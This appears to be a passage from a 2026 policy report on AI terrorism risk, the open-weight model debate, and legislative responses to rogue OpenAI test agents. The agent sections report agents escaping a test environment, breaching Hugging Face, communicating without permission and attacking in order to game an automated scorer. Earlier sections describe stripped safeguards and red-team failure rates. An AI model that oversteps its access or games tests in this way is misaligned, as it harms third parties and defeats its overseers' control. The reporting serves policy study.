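Neither explosion led to federal limits on AI models. After Palm Springs, prosecutors charged a man with supplying materials for the bomb. The closest response in Congress was the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a February 2025 bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to study how terrorists use AI but would not restrict any model. The House passed it without opposition in November 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (2025).

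The deadliest case was an explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed eleven people. Indian investigators allege that a member of the cell consulted a commercial language model about bomb-making (Small Wars Journal, 2026). McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, identifies the product as ChatGPT.

Organised groups use chatbots too. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described special units that advised commanders on weapons and tactics and managed paid accounts on services including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Most of the companies behind these services have also published the weights of some models, but the interviewees described using accounts,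 not running models themselves. Juelich does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out.

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), from the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, gives a wider count of more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 tools, which the announcement does not name. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, found at least 11 plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

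The closest evidence of an attacker using an unrestricted model is an online chat involving a supporter of Islamic State, who allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. Agenda Digitale's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026), which reports the case, mentions no attack. Such cases are probably under-recorded, because no company has logs of a model that runs on a terrorist's own computer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that open-weight models are safe.

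### How much the models help

Open and closed models have both given worrying results in tests of what they will tell a would-be attacker. Tech Against Terrorism put nearly 2,500 questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and judged that about a third of the answers gave more useful help than a web search. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was. The exceptions were two open-weight models that complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests after other people had removed their safeguards. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) describes a larger test in October, in which 60 per cent of more than 130 systems failed. In November the Government Accountability Office reported that four closed chatbots had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators, according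 to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026).

These tests measure what a model writes rather than what a person can do with it, a difference that matters most for biological weapons, which require laboratory skill as well as information. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and money, but its anthrax attacks still failed. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a set of harmless laboratory tasks that modelled work with viruses. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The results were consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of success, so the trial rules out a very large effect from those models, but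 a smaller effect could still be dangerous.

Models have improved greatly since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. There is less evidence on chemical weapons. Fifteen of the 27 models in Tech Against Terrorism's test gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources, but that category combines very different weapons, including ordinary bombs.

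Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months. "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a longer gap for hacking. Neither figure measures how much the models help with weapons. But if the gap is well under a year, the best open-weight models are now more capable overall than the closed models that prompted the safeguards of 2025, and no company can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy.

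### What a ban could and could not do

After a terrorist attack with a downloaded model, the obvious demand would be a ban on open-weight models. The terrorists might be dead or in prison, but the model's developer would be known, and no one could have stopped the model from spreading once it was published. A ban could take one of three forms.

A government could forbid developers under its jurisdiction to publish new models above a threshold. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but quickly becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Basing it on dangerous abilities would address the concern more directly, but would depend on tests that can miss some of those abilities.

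A government could also regulate the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. This would most affect the largest models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most users need a host. Hadley wants hosts to check customers who run stripped models at scale, but warns that a host in a permissive country could offer the same service to anyone with an account. Developers can also compress much of a large model's ability into a smaller one that runs on modest hardware.

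A ban on foreign models would keep them out of domestic companies and cloud services, but it would do little to stop a terrorist, who could download the weights from abroad and would already be planning a more serious crime than breaking the ban.

A ban in one country may not delay terrorists' access to dangerous models. Suppose a closed American model becomes dangerously capable today, the best Chinese open-weight model catches up in three months, and the best American one in six, which are roughly the gaps Raschka found. If the United States forbids only its own developers to publish the weights of such models, terrorists still get a dangerous model in three months. A ban would delay them only if China adopted it too, and only until a developer in another country caught up.

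A government cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. It could make it a crime to possess a model stripped of its safeguards, much as Japan did with sarin and the United States with pathogens. Police could then arrest a suspect before an attack, but they would have to find the file first, and the law would need exceptions for researchers who study such models.

### The dispute over openness

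Supporters of restrictions emphasise that publication is irreversible. If a closed model turns out to help with a weapon, its developer can fix it, block the user or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope that people use it. Hadley adds that anyone can run a model stripped of its safeguards cheaply and in private, which suits terrorists' known preference for simple and accessible tools. On this argument, restrictions introduced after a first attack would come too late to work.

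Opponents reply that a ban would target the wrong weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that people can remove an open model's safeguards within minutes, but notes that researchers have done the same to closed models whose developers let customers retrain them. Opponents also have a good argument in the attacks and plots of the past two years, because the attackers used ordinary chatbot accounts.

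Defenders also need models they can run themselves. A hospital or bank may be unable to send confidential records to an outside company, and a commercial model may refuse to help an investigator study malicious code. Hugging Face used an open-weight model for this kind of work when it investigated the 2026 breach. Openness also lets more researchers audit a model for flaws, although *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still judges that open weights favour attackers overall.

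The US government provided another argument for self-hosting on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers, as Khawam describes. Anyone who had built a defence on those models lost it without warning. The order also showed how much control a government has over a closed model.

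There is little evidence to support banning open-weight models to prevent conventional attacks, because closed chatbots offer similar help and the attacks rarely depend on it. The case for a ban is stronger for a future model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, since one mistaken release could contribute to a very large number of deaths. Despite its alarming results, Tech Against Terrorism does not want open models banned and prefers measures applied when models are tested and distributed.

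### Alternatives to a ban

Some alternatives act on the model and others on the materials an attacker needs:

| | Effect on models already downloaded | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing before release** | None | Foreign developers can ignore it, and tests can miss dangers |
| **Screening DNA orders** | Makes them less useful for some biological weapons | Customers can look for suppliers that do not screen |
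| **Liability** | None, though it may make developers and hosts more careful | Victims must show that the model contributed to the attack |
| **Control of materials** | Makes them less useful, whichever model the attacker has | Many dangerous materials have everyday uses |

Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before publishing a model and to disclose the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is very capable, the right decision may be a limited release or none. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release that had been tested this way. Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that this made a small model much harder to retrain for biological misuse, though it cannot stop a user from finding the information elsewhere.

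Testing achieves little if nobody can act on the result. British and American government evaluators published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities on 23 July 2026. The model completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code. Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, published the weights four days after the assessment.

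DNA screening and controls on materials do not depend on the AI developer's cooperation. DNA companies can also check who their customers are. Their screening needs regular updates, however, because Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI could redesign toxins in ways that some screening software missed. Controls on explosive ingredients would be more relevant to the attacks that have happened so far. The EU restricts the sale of these ingredients to the public, while the American programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapsed in 2023.

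Liability may work better against companies that host or modify models than against the original developer. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A terrorist's victims would still need evidence of what the model contributed, which may not exist if the terrorist downloaded the model.

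### The law in the United States, the EU and China

No US federal law prohibits developers from publishing model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks. A January 2025 rule put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones (King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*). The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States should export open-weight models rather than ban them (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)).

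An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release, focused on hacking. Ten days later the government used export law against Anthropic's closed models, but according to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export. Export rules generally exempt information that is already public, so the government would have to issue a similar order for an open-weight model before the developer published the weights.

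The EU's AI Act also permits open-weight models. It exempts many of them from some paperwork, but not those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to withdraw or recall a model. New EU product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

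Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to its public. The rules do not stop developers from publishing weights for use abroad, and government policy encourages open-source AI. To be effective, an American ban on open-weight models would therefore need an agreement with the Chinese government, which currently sees advantages in openness.

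Some of the prominent congressional bills of 2026 could restrict open weights indirectly, though none would ban them outright. According to Stan, a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. The power to block releases could cover the publication of weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to remain able to shut down their models, which is impossible once other people have copies. This requirement could effectively ban open models unless the final text exempted them.

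Another bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would instead promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If terrorists used a Chinese model, Congress could bar foreign models without abandoning its support for domestic ones. An attack with an American model would make that distinction much harder to defend. Breaking Defense (2026) carried a warning that a major AI-enabled attack could bring export controls, compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models, and that these could help China by slowing American developers. Opponents of a general ban would probably make the same argument after an attack.

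## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

Governments have already had to respond to rogue agents, whereas no publicly known attack has involved a downloaded open-weight model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to the test. They obtained some private data and, according to OpenAI (2026), also got into four accounts on other online services, all without any person telling them to.

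### July: a disclosure, a pause and a bill

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company deactivated the internal prototype that was mainly responsible and delayed some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the delay more broadly as a halt to the development of OpenAI's models. Either way, the halt was voluntary, and OpenAI could end it whenever it chose.

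On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill directly to the OpenAI incident. California's legislature had already passed a kill-switch requirement in Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lieu and Moran had probably started drafting before the incident was disclosed, because the two days between the disclosure and the bill's introduction left very little time to write it and find a sponsor in the other party.

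### September: inquiries, state laws and a second pause

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August and called the incident a "warning shot". On 3 September, five state legislators used the same phrase. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the leading laboratories to agree among themselves on externally verifiable limits to the pace of AI development. The five had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, but they expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act. They still wanted state, federal and international action.

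On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI. Senate Bill 813 has a state agency approve organisations to assess frontier models, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Their deadlines are January 2028 and January 2029. LaCasse notes that neither law contains a kill-switch provision. Both bills had been before the legislature since early 2025, so the breach did not prompt them, although it may have made them easier to pass.

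The next day Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He called the company "reckless" for not taking stronger action once its researchers knew what the agents were doing (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's own account partly supports this charge. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report. He sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October.

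Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

In August the White House gave a few technology companies an outline of its voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, but it did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for their release, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for them under freedom of information law.

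On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one, agents gathered data from the Department of Education, and in another they took information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. All of the information was already public. Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

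Within hours OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The incidents behind this second pause were much less serious than what prompted the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event the company had seen, and the Education Department found no sign that its website or databases had been affected. So OpenAI was probably reacting more to the series of incidents and to public pressure than to the damage to government websites. Altman had already joined the head of Anthropic in calling for a slowdown.

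On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety approval. He argued that OpenAI was unable to regulate its own technology properly (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI answered that it supported practical AI policies and additional safeguards (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*). The company had just scrapped a new model (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*).

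Uthmeier's request would have made a voluntary halt compulsory, but he made it in a lawsuit over a different problem. Florida was suing OpenAI for allegedly encouraging young people to commit crimes and acts of violence, and also wanted the court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes both requests). *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the lawsuit dates from the summer and connects ChatGPT to a mass shooting. Uthmeier was acting much like one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, who attach a new problem to a campaign already under way.

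### What happened to the federal bills

On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). This procedure skips committee work and debate, but a single objection defeats it, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which sides with Paul, says he objected because of the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. Senators did not vote on the bill, so the objection does not show that most of them opposed a kill switch.

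Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, for an AI safety board. Other proposals did not get as far as a formal objection, including the plan by Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In mid-September, none of the bills from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

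The most promising effort was a bill that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it the following week. By the next day they were disagreeing over how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

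The negotiators were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary would be able to ask for proof of these steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone.

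On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks, which had momentum 19 days earlier, had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement and that a committee could now take up the bill only in the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). OpenAI's disclosure about government websites and its second pause came near the end of those 19 days but did not keep the talks going. A second group of incidents had followed the first within about two months, much like the air crashes in Kingdon's interviews, but the election was only five weeks away and the new incidents had done no apparent harm.

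### After the November elections

The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Three days later, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that they planned many bills on AI systems and data centres. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described a debate among Senate Democrats over how best to introduce safeguards quickly.

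John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed the select committee. In a letter of 19 November to his party's rival candidates for majority leader, he complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan ready on the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He recommended independent evaluation of AI models and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human control. His reasons included lost jobs, energy bills, farmers' water, inequality, war and terrorism. He mentioned the danger of losing control of AI but not the OpenAI incidents, so they were at most one of many reasons for his proposal.

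In December the kill-switch proposals were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the House bill, has joined two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, to launch a House group on AI safety. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, supports a pause in AI development and wants a committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946.

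Rogue agents were still part of the debate over AI regulation on 4 December, when an article on the Democrats' plans opened with agents that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026)). But Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so they would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need at least 11 Republican senators if all 100 voted, as well as two-thirds of the House. In September Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

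### Governments outside the United States

Other governments had fewer grounds to act, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and the agencies whose websites the agents searched are all based in the United States. The EU also had less need for a new law, because the European Commission could already fine developers and order them to withdraw a model. But those powers mainly apply to models on the European market, and the model most responsible for the breach was an internal prototype.

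Britain contributed through its AI Security Institute, whose testing had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved in the breach, were increasingly able to carry out long hacking operations. OpenAI cited this work in its July disclosure and concluded that the breach had shown the same abilities in real systems. China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed with Trump in September to share information about AI dangers. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, can assess the evidence but cannot impose rules on developers or governments.

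### Demands, laws and voluntary steps

OpenAI itself took the strongest measures that anyone put into practice between July and early December:

| | Demanded or proposed | Newly enacted in the United States | Done voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training halt** | Sanders and Casar's bill, Florida's court request | None | Two pauses by OpenAI |
| **Emergency shutdown** | House and Senate kill-switch bills | None | OpenAI deactivated the prototype |
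| **Outside checks** | Van Hollen's request, Hickenlooper's plan | California's two laws, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | A limited review by two research organisations |
| **Disclosure** | Hawley's 16 questions | None | OpenAI's technical report and notices of other incidents |
| **Limits on the pace of development** | The state legislators' statement | None | OpenAI's pauses, but no verified agreement between laboratories |

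The theories of policy change predicted that a rogue-agent incident would lead to incident reporting, audits and shutdown powers, and legislators did propose such measures. California had prepared its two laws long before the breach. The federal government preferred voluntary commitments, which it set out in an accord with AI companies on 29 September.

A voluntary halt can begin within hours, because nobody has to draft a law or prove a case in court. It also leaves the developer to judge whether its own safeguards are good enough. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided when it would again allow new reactors to operate. OpenAI's pauses also did not bind its competitors, so the company may have lost part of its lead during each pause. That risk gives a company a reason to keep its pauses short, or to ask for rules that apply to everyone.

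The federal government may not have had the power to impose an equivalent halt. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the law allowed the government to order an industry-wide pause. The export law the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June controls who may access a technology, and it would be harder to use against a company training a model on its own computers.

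### Why Congress did not pass a law

The lack of visible damage is a strong explanation. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did not affect OpenAI's customer data or services. It also left no angry victim to testify before Congress. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and used the incident to argue for broad access to AI for defenders. The breach gave critics a company to blame, which is one of the conditions Balleisen linked to significant reform, but it caused little of the harm that is another.

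The election helps explain the timing. Senators had few working days left, and Democrats who expected to win may have preferred to wait until they could write the bill themselves. An election can also give politicians a reason to act, and Sanders said AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. But the negotiators already disagreed over how far to go before they ran out of time, so an earlier breach might not have produced a law either.

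Competition with China better explains why there was no compulsory halt than why there were no milder rules. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would be open to a pause that was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thought it unlikely. Neither argument is a strong objection to requiring developers to report incidents or let outsiders test their models, because those rules would slow American developers far less than a pause.

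The timing of the Senate's activity makes it hard to tell how much the incidents mattered. Hawley and Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI on 10 September, seven weeks after its first disclosure but only two days after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. People with knowledge of the discussions between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune said his resignation was the main reason for the talks.

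Coxon's warning harmed nobody and came from a different company, so its effect on the talks supports the rival hypothesis that an incident is only one of many possible triggers. But the warning would probably have received less attention without the breach. Hawley cited both the findings of OpenAI's investigation and the warnings from Anthropic researchers. Congress's August recess also explains part of the seven-week delay.

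There is better evidence that the type of incident influenced what legislators proposed. In 2025, attackers who had consulted chatbots set off explosions in Las Vegas and Palm Springs that injured 11 people. The closest response in Congress was a bill to study how terrorists use AI. The OpenAI agents injured nobody, but within two months members of Congress had proposed emergency shutdown powers and a pause in advanced AI development. One would expect this difference from Slovic's work on dread and unfamiliarity. The comparison is imperfect, because by the summer of 2026 models were more capable and the public was already more worried about AI.

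### The dispute over what the agents did

Some critics think OpenAI's account made the agents seem more independent than they were. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. Higgins also argues that journalists and politicians repeated a story that made the company's products look powerful, citing an OpenAI engineer who called the breach a "watershed moment" at a security conference and commentators who wrote that the agents had formed a society or even civilisations.

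Others objected to the language of rogue AI because it hides the people responsible. The writer Eryk Salvaggio said that companies build and deploy these systems and then blame "a system from nowhere". A September analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributed the breach to human decisions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over four and a half days, but argues that the number does not make an AI rogue. Dubach separates what the models did from what the system around them permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed.

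Hugging Face detected the break-in first, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on OpenAI's word. The agents' aims are harder for outsiders to check. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the models' behaviour, but Higgins notes that METR's report did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in making its models appear very capable, although its report included embarrassing admissions about missed warnings.

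Higgins goes too far in suggesting that the agents were coordinating as instructed. According to OpenAI, agents in the tests found their own way to communicate, and some of them noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. These records do not show that the agents had lasting goals or wanted to escape human control. OpenAI thinks they were mainly trying to cheat on a test. But they took harmful actions nobody had instructed, and OpenAI made those actions more likely by testing the agents with reduced safeguards. The agents' behaviour and the company's negligence could both be causes.

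The remedy politicians choose may depend on which cause they emphasise. Lieu, the House bill's Democratic sponsor, wrote that agents had chosen a leader and carried out an attack, a description Higgins calls panicked. A power to shut down the model is a natural response to that account. Hawley asked why OpenAI's staff had not stopped the agents sooner, which is a question about the company's management.

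## Finding the cause and the culprit

Politicians could argue over OpenAI's management after the July breach because the company had admitted that the agents were its own. Investigators usually start with much less information and have to establish which system acted, who ran it, whether anyone intended the harm, and whether AI made a difference.

### Four separate questions

Identifying the system that acted does not establish who was running it. OpenAI has disclosed other incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during hacking tests, but the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were running those tests. For attacks between states, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly separates findings on whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to international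 law on cyber operations, under which the fact that an attack came from government computers is "usually insufficient evidence" that the government was responsible.

Under the same framework, commanders can be responsible for harm they did not intend if they should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out and took no reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones. Logs cannot show whether AI made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

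After a terrorist attack planned with the help of a downloaded model, the hardest question is likely to be whether AI made a difference. Police could catch the attackers, find the model on their computer and still not know whether they could have carried out the attack without it. After a state-sponsored cyberattack, the harder question is usually who ran the operation, because hackers work through other people's machines and governments deny involvement.

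When an AI agent goes rogue, investigators can identify its operator by matching the victim's records to the developer's. Intent is harder to settle, because the developer may have been reckless even if nobody ordered the harm. After a market crash, the hardest task is isolating AI's contribution, since thousands of people and programs trade at once and prices might have fallen anyway.

### Tracing the Hugging Face breach

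Most of these dates come from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **8 July** | The main phase of the attack begins inside OpenAI's test |
| **11–13 July** | The attack reaches its peak |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unknown AI agent |
| **17 July** | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
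| **19 July** | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| **20 July** | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| **21 July** | OpenAI says so publicly |
| **26 August** | OpenAI and outside researchers publish their reports |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack accurately but could not name a culprit. The company had worked out how the agents got in and what they took, and had reported the breach to the police. It noticed that the attackers' software resembled a security research tool, which was a good clue, but anyone could have used such a tool. It did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model.

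Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. With it, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, without sending any stolen passwords outside its systems. The company advised others to have a model ready to run on their own systems before an attack, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

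*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the breach to show how evidence can be split between the victim and the developer. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but could not tell from the attack traffic who was running them, so it did not know to contact OpenAI. OpenAI had the agents' logs but did not know that the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

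Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company said its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI. Both could be true, because the internal alert came three days after Hugging Face said it had gone to the police.

The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to steal the answers to a test. Five weeks later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could pass those answers off as legitimate. The three investigators, two from METR and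 one from Redwood Research, based this conclusion on the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI could supply.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. Experts still disagreed about whether to blame the company or its models. The social scientist Hannes Cools stressed in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, emphasised that the models had carried out the hack without human direction.

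### Five days without a culprit

If an American official had blamed China on 17 July, the accusation would have sounded plausible, because Anthropic had attributed an AI-driven hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group eight months earlier. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A Chinese suspect would have given supporters of a ban a powerful example, but OpenAI's announcement the next day would have discredited it.

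A ban on Chinese models would also have hurt the victim. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that it would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had not worked. An American open-weight model, or a commercial one with special access for investigators, might have worked, so the case does not show that every company needs a Chinese model. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the breach.

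Military or economic retaliation within five days was unlikely, because the breach injured nobody and American governments have usually taken weeks or months to impose sanctions after a cyberattack. The same delay after a deadly attack would be more dangerous. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players who did not know whether more attacks were coming tended to favour more aggressive responses, according to Smith and colleagues. They wanted the government to be able to identify an agent's owner quickly and to tell an accident from an attack.

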